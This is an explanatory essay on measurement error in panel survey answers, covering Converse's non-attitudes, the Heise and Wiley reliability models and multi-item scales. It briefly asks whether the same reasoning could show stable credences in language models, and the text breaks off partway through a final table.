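# Measurement error in survey answers, multi-item scales, and whether the same reasoning supports stable credences in language models

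## Why unstable survey answers were read as missing opinions

Opinion surveys rest on the assumption that a person has a view on a public question and that the answer reports it. But when researchers put the same question to the same people twice, many who favour a policy in the first interview oppose it in the second. Others move the opposite way, so the overall percentages hardly change. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s over how to interpret these changes. One school concludes that people who waver in this way have no opinion. Another concludes that they have a steady opinion and that the survey question measures it poorly. The second school relies on a statistical model of measurement error that is not specific to people. It could also apply to a language model (a program trained to predict text, the kind behind chatbots) whose stated confidence in a claim varies with the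 wording of the question.

In a panel survey, researchers interview the same people more than once. Each round of interviews is a wave, and a single question is an item. Researchers usually measure how well answers persist by the over-time correlation, which is the correlation between answers to the same item in two waves. Suppose that 50 of 100 people favour a policy and 50 oppose it in each wave. If all 100 repeat their answers, the correlation is 1. If the second answers are unrelated to the first, about 50 people will repeat theirs by chance, and the correlation will be about 0. With an even split, the correlation is the share who repeat minus the share who switch, so 65 repeaters and 35 switchers give a correlation of 0.30. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) tabulates two questions from a 1980 American panel on which only about half the respondents gave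 the same answer six months later.

In a measurement model, the true attitude is the unobserved position that is assumed to lie behind a person's answers. Random error is the part of an answer that varies unpredictably from one asking to the next, for reasons such as a passing mood or a misheard word, and it averages out over many askings. Response bias, which does not average out, is a systematic tendency to favour one end or label of the scale whatever the item says, such as agreeing with every statement an interviewer reads aloud.

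Reliability is the share of the variance (the spread) in answers that comes from differences in true attitudes, or true variance divided by total variance (Erikson 1979, *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes*). If true attitudes have a variance of 1 and random error adds 2, reliability is one third. Stability is the correlation between true attitudes at two times. A low correlation between answers at two times can come from low reliability or low stability, and that correlation alone does not show which.

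A true attitude is a latent variable, a quantity that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from the pattern of answers. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow thinks rain is more likely than not but isn't sure.

### The interviews of 1956, 1958 and 1960

The dispute began with evidence from the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan, which interviewed a national sample of Americans in 1956 and interviewed the same people again in 1958 and 1960. According to the interviewers' material (American National Election Studies [ANES], 1958), one aim of the second round was to assess "basic and important shifts in political opinions".

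Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, examined answers on eight policy issues. Respondents judged whether the federal government should make sure everyone who wants work can find a job and help towns build schools, and whether the country should give economic aid to poorer nations. They also judged whether government "should leave things like electric power and housing for private businessmen to handle". The other four issues were school desegregation, fair treatment of Black Americans in jobs and housing, soldiers overseas, and isolationism.

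On the typical item, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, and ten in twenty could have done so by chance. Smith's *Nonattitudes* (1981), a review of the literature that followed, puts the correlations between answers given two years apart at 0.3 to 0.5. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) note in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* that a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40 is barely visible in a scatter plot. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one wave's answers that the other wave's answers predict. Converse's *Comment* (1974) put that share at roughly 10 per cent for the power-and-housing item and above 20 per cent for few of the others.

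The same people, in the same interviews, gave far steadier answers about which party they belonged to. Among the policy issues, answers were most stable on those about Black Americans or jobs, less stable on foreign aid, and least stable on power and housing. Converse estimated that eighteen in twenty congressmen would have stayed on the same side of an issue over two years. He had no repeated interviews with congressmen and based the estimate on how well their answers matched their votes, so the contrast between politicians and the public rests partly on inference.

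Converse had two main reasons for rejecting the idea that correlations were low simply because Americans were changing their minds. First, the overall totals barely moved, so large numbers of people changing their minds in one direction would have had to be offset almost exactly by people changing in the other. The second, stronger reason was that the correlations did not fall over time as gradual change would predict. If people change their minds a little in every period, the changes should accumulate. Answers that correlate at 0.35 over two years should correlate at about 0.35 × 0.35, or 0.12, over four if opinions keep drifting at the same rate.

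Converse found instead that he could predict a person's answer in 1960 as well from the answer in 1956 as from the answer in 1958. He argued that no single process of change shared by all respondents could produce this result, because if everyone had the same fixed chances of moving from one answer to another, the four-year correlation would be lower than the two-year correlation.

### The black-and-white model

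Converse thought that only two simple mixtures of processes could produce correlations that stay low and flat. In the first, some people deliberately switch sides at every interview, remembering for two years which side they took last time. He dismissed this as nonsensical. In the second, which became known as the "black-and-white" model, some people hold a fixed opinion and repeat it at every interview, while everyone else answers at random, so nobody changes from one real opinion to another.

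Suppose 1,000 people answer the same question in each wave, and their answers split evenly. Three hundred hold a fixed view, and 700 toss a coin each time. Between the first and second waves, 350 of the coin-tossers switch sides and 350 happen to repeat their answer, so 650 people stay on the same side and the correlation is 0.30. The correlation between the first and third waves is also 0.30, even though they are four years apart instead of two, because each coin toss is independent of the earlier ones.

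The model can also be tested against the data. Anyone who switched answers between the first two waves must be a coin-tosser, so among the 350 switchers the correlation between the second and third answers should be 0. The 650 who repeated their answer are 300 people with fixed views and 350 coin-tossers who gave the same answer twice by chance, so among them the correlation should be 300/650, or about 0.46.

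Converse tried this first on the power-and-housing item, which he picked in advance as the likeliest to fit. It was the most ideological item in the set and the least stable. It was also remote from most people's experience, and little had happened between 1956 and 1960 that might have changed the minds of those who did hold a view. The correlation between 1956 and 1958 was 0.24. From this and the pattern of switching, the model implied correlations between 1958 and 1960 of 0.00 for those who had switched sides and 0.47 for those who had not. The actual values were 0.004 and 0.49. (Converse used four answer categories, strong and weak on each side, so his figures do not follow exactly from the round numbers above.)

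The very close fit is weaker evidence for a mix of believers and coin-tossers than it seems, because a population in which everybody has an opinion but reports it unreliably gives the same results when answers are sorted into only two sides. Suppose that all 1,000 people have a lean, half in favour and half against, and each gives the answer that matches it 77 times in 100. About 350 people again switch between any two waves. The switchers' second answers again predict nothing about their third, because a person who leans in favour is as likely to go from no to yes as from yes to no. Among those who repeated themselves, the correlation is again about 0.46. Converse's four categories make the test somewhat sharper, because a move from strong agreement to weak disagreement is some evidence of which way the person leans, but they do not make it decisive.

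In a note, Converse considered a rival explanation of this kind, that the people who seemed to answer at random fully understood the question and were torn exactly fifty-fifty. He thought it absurd that one question would get firm answers from one group and leave everyone else evenly torn. He added that the data could be explained without anyone having a 60 or 80 per cent chance of agreeing. That is correct, but the made-up case above shows that the data don't rule such people out.

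The other seven issues fit the model less well. Converse gave an example in which the model predicted correlations of 0.00 and 0.47 but the observed ones were 0.07 and 0.35, and he doubted that any of the seven would pass a formal test of fit. He attributed the discrepancies to a small "third force" of people who had moved from one genuine opinion to an opposite one. He admitted that he could not test this unequivocally, but argued that the near-perfect fit of one issue made a similar account of the others reasonable. Ten years later, in the *Comment*, he wrote that the model should not be used on the other items at all, because true attitudes on them had changed. Zaller and Feldman likewise describe the model as an extreme claim that Converse meant only for highly abstract issues.

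### From random answers to non-attitudes

Converse still drew a broad conclusion in 1964, writing that "large portions of an electorate do not have meaningful beliefs", even on issues that politicians had fought over for years. He called the people with real opinions on an issue its "issue public". None of the eight issue publics included a clear majority of the electorate, and the one for power and housing included less than 20 per cent. This is lower than the 30 per cent in the made-up case partly because Converse also left out anyone who had said in any wave that they had no opinion. He did not conclude that most citizens had no political opinions at all, because different issues engaged different people. Someone might have firm views on civil rights and none on foreign aid.

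Converse later called an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter a "non-attitude", a term that appears in the title of his 1970 chapter, *Attitudes and Non-Attitudes*. In Smith's summary of this work, some non-attitudes are "self-confessed", because the person says "don't know", and others are hidden behind an ordinary answer. People hide them to conceal ignorance, to please the interviewer, or because they think respondents are supposed to answer.

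An experiment on the 1978 General Social Survey, a national American survey, gives some independent evidence that this happens. When people were asked to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7 per cent said "don't know" if the question did not offer that option, and 22.4 per cent chose it if the question did. So a sizeable group will name a position when "don't know" is not offered. The experiment does not show that the positions they name are random, which Converse's model also requires.

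The concept of a non-attitude is also rather vague. Smith asks whether it covers people who had never thought about an issue but who understand the question and answer sincerely on the spot, or people whose views are merely weak and confused. Erikson objects, more technically, that even a person who answers at random has some average answer over many imagined askings, and measurement theory defines the true attitude as that average. On power and housing, the supposed guessers had a 0.586 probability of giving a "pro" answer. By the usual definition this is their true position, so "non-attitude" is a misnomer. I think this objection is correct but not very damaging, because a long-run average need not correspond to anything the person believes.

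### What was at stake

Classic democratic theory assumed that citizens had views on public questions and could reward or punish politicians for their policies. If most citizens have no such views, it is hard to say what politicians are answering to. As Achen (1975) wrote in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, "democratic theory loses its starting point". Leaders in a democracy also gain legitimacy by claiming that many people support them, and Converse thought observers were too quick to assume that supporters share their leaders' beliefs. A voter may back a legislator out of enthusiasm for tax cuts without opposing the welfare spending that the legislator wants to cut.

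Researchers still worry that unstable answers reflect missing opinions. Freeder and colleagues used American and British panel surveys from the 1970s to 2016, and estimate that only about 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

### Two replies, and a second question

Achen replied to Converse that nearly all the inconsistency came from vague questions and answer categories, not the respondents. Converse had anticipated the charge of bad wording. He said the items asked about the same issues that politicians were arguing over, so difficulty in answering them was itself informative. He also looked at people who had raised a subject such as civil rights unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on that subject were much steadier and began to approach the steadiness of party loyalty, so the same wording worked well for people who cared about the matter.

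The other reply is that the randomness comes from the respondent. Converse's non-attitudes are the extreme version of this view. In Zaller and Feldman's milder version, most people hold conflicting ideas about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. On both replies, the answers contain a great deal of randomness, but only the first entitles a researcher to say that the respondent had a definite opinion all along.

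Language models raise a similar problem. A model asked how likely a claim is to be true might answer 80 per cent, then 60 per cent when the question is reworded. Each prompt is like a survey item. The model may have a stable credence that both answers measure with some error, as Achen would say of a voter. Or each wording may produce its own figure, with no stable credence behind them.

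## Splitting an answer into attitude and error

The case for steady opinions behind unsteady answers starts from a short equation:

answer = true attitude + random error

A survey question might have five possible answers, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. A woman whose true attitude is 3.6 might answer 4 in one interview, an error of +0.4, and 3 in the next, an error of −0.6.

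The equation has content only when combined with assumptions about the error, because any number can be split into two parts. First, a person's errors average zero over many imagined askings. This is true by definition, because the true attitude is the person's average answer, a convention that Alwin (1989), in *Problems in the estimation and interpretation of the reliability of survey data*, takes from the theory of mental tests. Second, errors are unrelated to the attitude, so strong supporters of a policy are no more likely than its opponents to answer too high or too low. Third, the error in one interview does not help to predict the error in the next. Mishearing a word fits this assumption well, but remembering an earlier answer and repeating it to seem consistent violates it.

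### How error lowers a correlation

A correlation is the covariance of two quantities (a measure of how far they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations, which are the square roots of their variances. Random error affects only the denominator.

To see why, write the answers in two waves as T1 + e1 and T2 + e2, where T is the true attitude and e the error. Their covariance has four parts: T1 with T2, T1 with e2, e1 with T2, and e1 with e2. The assumptions set the last three to zero, so the covariance of the answers equals the covariance of the true attitudes. But the errors also spread the answers out, which makes the standard deviations larger and the correlation smaller. Since reliability is the true share of the variance, the standard deviation of the true attitudes is the standard deviation of the answers times the square root of the reliability. Therefore:

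observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability in wave 1 × reliability in wave 2)

Suppose the true attitudes and the errors each have a variance of 1 in both waves, so that reliability is 0.5, and the true attitudes correlate at 0.8 across waves. The answers then have a covariance of 0.8 and a variance of 2 in each wave, so the observed correlation is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. Converse found correlations of about this size for policy questions, and here one arises even though people's opinions changed little.

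The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out this shrinkage, which statisticians call attenuation, in 1904. A researcher who knows that the reliability is 0.5 can divide an observed correlation of 0.4 by 0.5 to recover the 0.8. Attenuation also weakens the correlation between an answer and anything else, such as a vote. Alwin notes that reliability limits how strong these correlations can be. An item with a reliability of 0.5 can't correlate with any other variable at more than √0.5, about 0.71, even if the attitude behind it completely determines that variable.

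### Why two interviews are not enough

To correct for attenuation, a researcher has to know the reliability, and a researcher can't estimate it from two interviews alone. If reliability is the same in both waves, the observed correlation is reliability times stability. A correlation of 0.40 could come from a reliability of 0.5 and a stability of 0.8, from perfectly stable attitudes and a reliability of 0.4, or from a perfectly reliable question and a stability of 0.4. Interviewing more people would make the estimate of the correlation more precise, but it wouldn't separate reliability from stability.

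Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, a report on repeated interviews in the General Social Survey, note that researchers ask the same person the same question twice for two purposes, to calculate measurement error and to measure true change. If a person switches sides, either could be the reason. A very short gap between interviews makes true change less likely, since few people revise their views on foreign aid overnight. But Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, points out that a retest within a few days may give a reliability that is too high, because people remember what they said, while a gap of several months may give one that is too low.

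In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that a third interview makes it possible to separate error from change. Error lowers the correlation between any two waves by the same factor, whether two years apart or four. Change accumulates, so it lowers the correlation between the first and third waves more than the correlation between neighbouring waves.

Turning this into an estimate takes two more assumptions. Heise assumed that reliability is the same in all three waves. He also assumed that a person's true attitude in one wave depends only on the true attitude in the wave before, plus new influences unconnected with anything earlier. The stability from wave 1 to wave 3 is then the product of the stabilities over the two shorter intervals. Writing R for reliability, s12 for the stability between waves 1 and 2, and r12 for the observed correlation between them, the model gives three equations:

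r12 = R × s12

r23 = R × s23

r13 = R × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two gives R × R × s12 × s23, which is R times r13. Dividing by r13 leaves the reliability, and the stabilities follow:

R = r12 × r23 / r13

s12 = r13 / r23

s23 = r13 / r12

Suppose the observed correlations are 0.45 between waves 1 and 2, 0.48 between waves 2 and 3, and 0.40 between waves 1 and 3. Reliability is 0.45 × 0.48 / 0.40 = 0.54. Stability is 0.40 / 0.48 = 0.83 over the first interval and 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89 over the second. Multiplying the two gives a stability of about 0.74 over the whole period.

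If the answers contained no error, the correlation between waves 1 and 3 would be 0.45 × 0.48, or about 0.22. If nobody's true attitude had changed, that correlation would be about as high as the other two. The actual correlation, 0.40, is much closer to the second case, so by the formula, most of the instability comes from error.

In Converse's panel, answers given four years apart correlated about as strongly as answers given two years apart. If all three correlations between waves are 0.35, Heise's formula gives a reliability of 0.35 and a stability of exactly 1. Converse had used this pattern to argue that people were not gradually changing their minds. In Heise's model, it means that every respondent has a fixed attitude and the question measures it badly.

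### Equal reliability or equal error

David Wiley and James Wiley objected in 1970 to the assumption that reliability is the same in every wave. Reliability depends on how much people differ as well as on how good the question is. If a political crisis drives people further apart on an issue, the variance of true attitudes rises and so does reliability, although the question is no clearer than before. The Wileys assumed that the error variance is the same in every wave, and they worked with variances and covariances because correlations don't show how spread out the answers are.

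In their solution, as Valera sets it out, the true variance in wave 2 is the covariance of waves 1 and 2 times the covariance of waves 2 and 3, divided by the covariance of waves 1 and 3. The error variance is the total variance in wave 2 minus that true variance. The true variance in wave 1 or wave 3 is the total variance in that wave minus the same error variance.

The choice between the two assumptions matters whenever the variance of the answers changes. For example, the correlations might still be 0.45, 0.48 and 0.40 while the variance grows from 0.8 to 1.0 to 1.2 over the three waves.

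| | Heise (equal reliabilities) | Wiley and Wiley, 1970 (equal error variances) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability in wave 1 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Reliability in wave 2 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Reliability in wave 3 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Stability, wave 1 to wave 2 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Stability, wave 2 to wave 3 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The two methods always give the same reliability for the middle wave. In this example they give different answers about when people changed their minds. Heise's assumption puts more of the change in the first interval, and the Wileys' assumption puts more of it in the second. We can't tell from the correlations alone which assumption is right.

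Both methods can give sensible results. Valera applied them to a test of knowledge about natural family planning, which 74 adults took before a three-day training course, straight after it, and six months later. Scores on the first two tests correlated at only 0.59. With either method, the estimated reliability was about 0.98 and the estimated stability between the first two tests was about 0.60. Under these models, nearly all the change in people's relative scores was real change in knowledge, as one would hope after a course on the subject.

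In Valera's other example, thirty pupils answered questions about the coastal environment before a slide show and twice afterwards. The Wileys' method gave a correlation of about 1.17 between true attitudes in the first two tests, and a negative variance for the new influences between those tests. Both estimates are impossible, since a correlation can't exceed 1 and a variance can't be negative. In Heise's formulas, the estimated stability over the first interval is above 1 whenever the first answers predict the third answers better than the second answers do, which can easily happen by chance in a group of thirty.

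Larger samples reduce the problem but do not remove it. With 1,000 respondents, a correlation of 0.40 has a margin of error of about 0.05. If r13 in the worked example were 0.35 instead of 0.40, reliability would be 0.62 and the stabilities 0.73 and 0.78. If it were 0.45, reliability would be 0.48 and the stabilities 0.94 and 1.00. An ordinary sampling error in one correlation can therefore determine whether the public appears to be changing its mind a good deal or hardly at all.

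### Achen's estimates

In 1975 Achen applied a model of this family, which he had developed independently of the Wileys, to Converse's panel. The Wileys' model required a scale with a meaningful zero, and answers such as "agree strongly" do not provide one. Answers to the policy questions correlated at roughly 0.2 to 0.45 between waves, and Achen estimated that the true attitudes correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8. If the true correlation is 0.75 and the observed one is 0.35, reliability is a little under one half, so more than half the variance in answers to such a question would be error.

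In his notes Achen named two assumptions that the data probably violate. The first is that error is unrelated to the attitude. A person whose true opinion is "strongly agree" can err only towards the middle of the scale. The second is that the error variance stays constant across waves. People at the ends of the scale have less room for error than people in the middle, so the variance stays constant only if the distribution of opinion does. Achen noted that the distributions in the three waves were nearly the same. He also merged the answer categories into three, which should have made the first problem worse, and got virtually identical results.

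These checks are reassuring on the points they cover. But Achen calculated the reliabilities only from people who gave an opinion in all three waves, so his estimates describe the more opinionated part of the electorate.

Smith points out that Achen and the other scholars who blamed the survey questions agreed with Converse that real changes of mind explain little of the instability in answers. They disagreed about what explains the rest.

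### A model that fits any three waves

Three waves give three correlations, and Heise's model has three unknowns: one reliability and two stabilities. The Wileys' model uses three variances and three covariances to estimate six unknowns. Both models are exactly identified, meaning there is just enough data to estimate the unknowns and none left over to test whether the model is right.

Suppose that in a group of adults, height correlates with shoe size at 0.7, shoe size with weight at 0.6, and height with weight at 0.5. If we treat these three traits as three waves of the same measurement, Heise's formulas give a reliability of 0.84 and stabilities of 0.83 and 0.71. These values look reasonable and fit the correlations exactly, even though height, shoe size and weight are not one trait measured three times. Achen's estimates also fit Converse's panel automatically, so the fit is no evidence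 for them.

With more than three waves, researchers can test whether a model fits the data. Five waves give ten correlations, while Heise's model has only five unknowns (one reliability and four stabilities). The political scientist Stanley Feldman used five-wave data. In *Measuring Issue Preferences* (1990), he argued that the dispute had lasted over 20 years partly because three-wave panels could not show how well either side's model fitted and gave unreliable estimates of the error variance.

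Feldman re-estimated the measurement models with a five-wave panel and then examined why some people's answers were less stable than others'. He found evidence consistent with both Converse's non-attitudes and measurement error, concluded that neither model could adequately account for the data, and proposed a third interpretation. According to Zaller and Feldman, analyses of three- and five-wave panels strongly suggest that almost all the instability is random rather than systematic change. So the five-wave data support what Converse and Achen already agreed on, that the instability is mostly random, but don't settle whether it comes from non-attitudes or measurement error.

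### Errors that last from one interview to the next

The models assume that errors in different waves are unrelated. Alwin divides an answer more finely, into the true attitude, constant effects of the wording, other stable traits that the question happens to pick up, errors that persist between interviews, and errors that do not. Only the errors that do not persist behave as the simple equation requires. The models attribute anything that repeats across waves to the attitude, including persistent errors.

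A fixed answering habit can make attitudes look much steadier than they are. Suppose that 30 per cent of the variance in answers comes from true attitudes, 20 per cent from a fixed habit such as giving the respectable answer, and 50 per cent from random error. Suppose also that true attitudes in neighbouring waves correlate at only 0.5. The observed correlations will be 0.35 between neighbouring waves and about 0.28 between the first and third. Heise's formulas then give a reliability of 0.45 and a stability of 0.79, while the true values are 0.30 and 0.5.

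Some errors do persist in this way. *Estimating Measurement Error in Longitudinal Data Using the Longitudinal MultiTrait MultiError Approach* varied the questions experimentally in three waves of a British panel and used a statistical model to separate several kinds of error. According to the study, social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, was highly stable across the waves, but the effects of question format were not. Whether an error persists therefore depends on its type.

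Achen gave a good argument that one persistent error, a habit of agreeing or disagreeing with whatever the interviewer reads out, is an unlikely source of the high stability. To give liberal answers to both civil rights questions, respondents had to agree with one and disagree with the other, and the same was true of the questions on foreign aid and isolationism. Such a habit would therefore have weakened the correlation within each pair, yet these two pairs had the highest correlations between issues after correction for error. The argument does not rule out social desirability, because someone who wanted to appear tolerant would have given the liberal answer to both civil rights questions regardless of the wording.

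The model can include persistent error. *A Note On Correlated Errors in Repeated Measurements* (James Wiley and Mary Glenn Wiley, 1974) showed how to estimate a three-wave model in which errors as well as true scores are correlated over time. But three waves still supply only six variances and covariances, so any new unknown requires another assumption elsewhere.

### Fluctuations that are real

Lasting errors make attitudes look too stable. Conversely, the model counts real but temporary states of mind as error.

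A model that separates real change from measurement error can fit the data very well and still give estimates that are hard to believe. The clearest demonstration uses counts of published articles rather than opinions. In *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976) used the Science Citation Index, a catalogue of journal articles, to count the articles that 240 chemists published each year from 1965 to 1968. With four waves of data, a model like Heise's has to satisfy one extra condition, and it did so easily. It put the reliability of the counts at about 0.64 and the stability of the chemists' output between the two middle years at 0.95. But clerical errors in the catalogue can hardly account for over a third of the variance in the counts, and scientists' output probably varies more from year to year than a stability of 0.95 implies.

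So they counted the articles for 1967 again in a separate catalogue, *Chemical Abstracts*. Adding this second count raised the estimated reliability for that year to about 0.94, but the model now fitted very badly. They replaced it with a model in which each chemist has a fairly steady propensity to publish, and the number of articles in a given year depends on that propensity and the circumstances of the year. The new model fitted acceptably. It gave the counts a reliability of 0.94 as a measure of articles actually published, and about 0.64 as a measure of the propensity to publish. The first model's estimate of 0.64 was reasonable for the propensity but too low for the accuracy of the counts, because the model had treated real good and bad years as counting errors.

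An opinion could fluctuate in the same way. A man who has just read about a wasteful dam project may really oppose foreign aid on the day of the interview and support it again a month later. Both answers accurately reflect what he thought at the time, but his temporary opposition would count as error in a panel model, where his "true attitude" is whatever carries over from wave to wave.

Hargens and colleagues think that panel models of this kind suit things that stay the same unless something acts on them, but not things that people have to produce afresh each time, such as articles. The dispute over survey answers is partly about which kind of thing an opinion is. Achen's true attitudes are the first kind. On Zaller and Feldman's account, people construct their answers afresh at each interview, so their opinions are more like articles. The chemists' second catalogue showed which description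 was right in that case, but researchers have no independent record of opinions to compare with survey answers.

Even with the second catalogue, statistics alone could not show which model was right. Another model, which kept the original account and let the errors of the two catalogues correlate at about 0.82, fitted the chemists' data exactly as well. Hargens and colleagues rejected it because they judged that two separate organisations were very unlikely to make the same mistakes.

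### Coin-tossers with true attitudes

A limitation that matters more for the dispute is that the models give the same result even if Converse is right. In the made-up population described earlier, 300 people out of 1,000 hold a fixed view and 700 toss a coin in every wave, so all three correlations between waves are 0.30. Heise's formula therefore gives a reliability of 0.30 and a stability of 1, as if the public had unchanging attitudes and the question were very poor.

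Each coin-tosser has a true attitude in the sense Erikson pointed out, exactly halfway between the two sides, and it never changes. The 300 believers have true attitudes at the two ends, and these don't change either. So the formula correctly gives perfectly stable true attitudes and an error share of 70 per cent of the variance, even though 700 of these people have no opinion. High stability after correction shows that whatever the answers share from wave to wave is steady, but it doesn't show that most people have an opinion of their own. To investigate that, Achen and Erikson compared the errors of informed and uninformed respondents.

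Zaller and Feldman complain that error makes up at least half the variance of typical attitude items by all estimates, yet researchers know so little about where it comes from that the term is just another name for "unexplained variance". They add that statistical corrections create a "comfortable illusion" of fixed attitudes underneath the noise. This is a fair criticism of the interpretation, but the corrected correlations still show that answers can be as unstable as those Converse found without many people really changing their minds.

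The estimates are also hard to check. A table of answers is enough to confirm that 35 people in 100 switched sides. To find out how much of an estimated true correlation of 0.8 comes from the data and how much from the assumptions, a reader has to work through the algebra and try other assumptions. Alwin thinks panel designs are probably the best way to isolate random error, but warns that without a model for interpreting them, such estimates are likely to be "large amounts of meaningless numbers". Averaging the answers to many questions on one subject also reduces random error, and it requires no assumption about how attitudes change between waves.

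## Averaging many questions

Random errors tend to cancel when many answers are averaged. Someone who misreads one question about government spending may seem to support it more than she does, and misreading another may make her seem to support it less, so the average of twenty answers will usually be closer to her real view than any one answer. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, applied this principle to the dispute over unstable opinions and concluded that much of the instability comes from measuring each opinion with a single item. They found that it shrinks when researchers use a multi-item scale, a score made by averaging or factor-analysing several items on one subject.

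### How an average reduces error

Suppose that K items measure the same true attitude, each with error variance E, and that a person's error on one item is unrelated to her error on any other. The average of her answers equals her true attitude plus the average of her K errors. Variances of unrelated quantities add, so the sum of the K errors has variance K × E. Dividing that sum by K divides its variance by K², so the average error has variance E/K. The true attitude is the same in every answer, so averaging doesn't change its variance.

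The woman in the earlier example had a true attitude of 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. If her answers to single questions are typically off by one point (a standard deviation of 1), the average of four answers is typically off by half a point, and the average of sixteen by a quarter of a point. Each halving of the error takes four times as many questions.

Real questions are not equally good, and adding a bad one can make an average worse. Ansolabehere, in *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error*, a set of lecture slides, notes that this depends on how noisy the new item is compared with the old ones and on how many there already are. The exact rule follows from the same algebra. If K items have an average error variance of E and a new item has an error variance of v, the error variance of the longer average is (K × E + v) / (K + 1)². This is less than E/K only if

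v < (2 + 1/K) × E

Adding a second question therefore improves on the first alone unless its error variance is more than three times as large. In a long scale, the limit for a new item is about twice the average error variance of the existing items. For example, the average of three items with an error variance of 1 each has an error variance of 0.33. Adding an item with an error variance of 2 lowers this to 0.31, but adding one with 2.5 raises it to 0.34. These limits apply to unweighted averages. If a researcher knows which items are noisy and gives them less weight, even a poor item helps a little.

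### The Spearman–Brown formula

Reliability is the true variance divided by the total variance, so dividing the error by K raises it by a predictable amount. If a single item has a true variance of R and an error variance of 1 − R, its reliability is R. The average of K such items has a true variance of R and an error variance of (1 − R)/K. Its reliability is therefore R / (R + (1 − R)/K), and multiplying the top and bottom by K gives

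reliability of K items = K × R / (1 + (K − 1) × R)

Spearman, who had worked out attenuation, and William Brown published this formula separately in 1910. If a single item has a reliability of 0.5, the average of two items has a reliability of 0.67, five 0.83 and ten 0.91, so the first few extra items help most. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 takes nine items if each has a reliability of 0.5, and 21 if each has 0.3.

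Textbooks usually derive the formula for parallel items, which measure the same true attitude with the same error variance. Hardly any set of survey questions meets that standard, but Ellis and Sijtsma, in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, showed that long tests do not need to meet it. If researchers draw the items at random from a large pool and the errors are uncorrelated, reliability approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives, even if the items differ in quality and measure several different things. The main exception is a pool in which the items have nothing in common on average, because then the true scores cancel along with the errors.

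Short tests are less predictable. In simulations, Ellis and Sijtsma predicted the reliability of lengthened tests from that of shorter ones. The formula overestimated the average reliability of the longer tests by at most 0.02 when all the items depended on one ability, and by up to 0.12 when they drew on five unrelated abilities. Predictions for individual tests varied more. When they predicted the reliability of a 50-item test on one ability from 20 of its items, the error averaged 0.02 but reached 0.43 in the worst case.

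These results mean that survey questions don't have to be interchangeable for averaging to work. But a long scale becomes reliable even when its items measure five different things, so we can't conclude from high reliability that a scale measures one opinion.

### Issue scales in the 1990s panels

Ansolabehere and colleagues used panels from the American National Election Studies, a survey series that includes Converse's interviews from 1956 to 1960. They sorted questions into broad areas, such as moral issues and government involvement in the economy, and made a scale for each.

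Freeder and colleagues, who later copied the procedure, describe its main steps. It standardises each item by subtracting the item's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that an item with seven possible answers doesn't count for more than one with three. It then combines the items by principal component factor analysis, which gives more weight to the items that correlate most strongly with the rest. The procedure estimates missing answers for respondents who answered at least three quarters of the items, and drops those who answered fewer. Like Achen's requirement of an opinion in every wave, dropping them removes some of the people most likely to hold non-attitudes.

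Across the panels of the 1990s, Ansolabehere and colleagues found these average over-time correlations:

| Measure | Correlation between waves |
|---|---|
| Single issue questions | 0.46 |
| Issue scales | 0.77 |
| Party identification | 0.79 |

The answer to a typical single question explains about 21 per cent of the variance in answers to the same question in the next wave, while a scale score explains about 59 per cent of the variance in the next wave's scale score. When scales are used, Converse's contrast between the stability of policy answers and that of answers about party nearly disappears.

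The comparison with party slightly favors the issue scales, however, because it sets an average of many questions against a single one. Ansolabehere puts random error at roughly one seventh of the variance in answers about party identification. Dividing the observed correlation for party identification, 0.79, by six sevenths gives a true correlation of about 0.92. A similar correction for economic opinions, explained below, gives about 0.79. Party loyalty still seems steadier than economic opinions, but economic opinions are much steadier than single questions suggest.

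### One question or twenty-three

The effect of length is clearest in the economic scale for 1990 and 1992. The average over-time correlation was 0.41 with one item and 0.76 with 23. Many scales of each intermediate length are possible (23 items make 253 pairs, for instance), and Ansolabehere plots the correlations for each length as a box showing how widely they vary.

Two waves of one question can't separate reliability from stability, as the last section explained, but two waves of many questions can. Random error lowers the correlation for a single item a great deal and the correlation for a long scale only slightly, while real change lowers both by the same factor. Let s be the stability of the true attitude and q the ratio of error variance to true variance in a single item. The over-time correlation is then s / (1 + q) for one item and s / (1 + q/K) for a scale of K items. Taking reciprocals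 gives

1 / item correlation = (1 + q) / s

1 / scale correlation = (1 + q/K) / s

Multiplying the second line by K and subtracting the first removes q, because K + q − 1 − q = K − 1. Rearranging gives the formula that Ansolabehere and colleagues used:

true correlation = (K − 1) / (K / scale correlation − 1 / item correlation)

For the economic scale, the error-corrected correlation is 22 / (23/0.76 − 1/0.41) = 0.79. The scale's uncorrected correlation of 0.76 is already close to this because averaging 23 items leaves little error.

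The reliability of a single item is its over-time correlation divided by the true correlation. Here it is 0.41/0.79, or 0.52, which leaves 48 per cent of the variance as error. Ansolabehere and colleagues likewise estimate that about half the variance in a single item is error. Their figure is slightly higher than one calculated from the rounded averages, because they averaged the reciprocals of the items' correlations, and the average of several reciprocals is larger than the reciprocal of the average. For instance, correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 average 0.4, whose reciprocal is 2.5, but their reciprocals average 2.67. A larger reciprocal means a lower item correlation and so a little more error.

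The estimated true correlation of 0.79 falls within the range of 0.7 to 0.8 that Achen calculated from Converse's panel. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods rest on different assumptions, though the estimates cover different decades and questions.

Multiplying the stability of 0.79 by the reliability from the Spearman–Brown formula shows what a scale of any length should produce if the model is right:

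| Number of items | Reliability | Expected correlation between waves |
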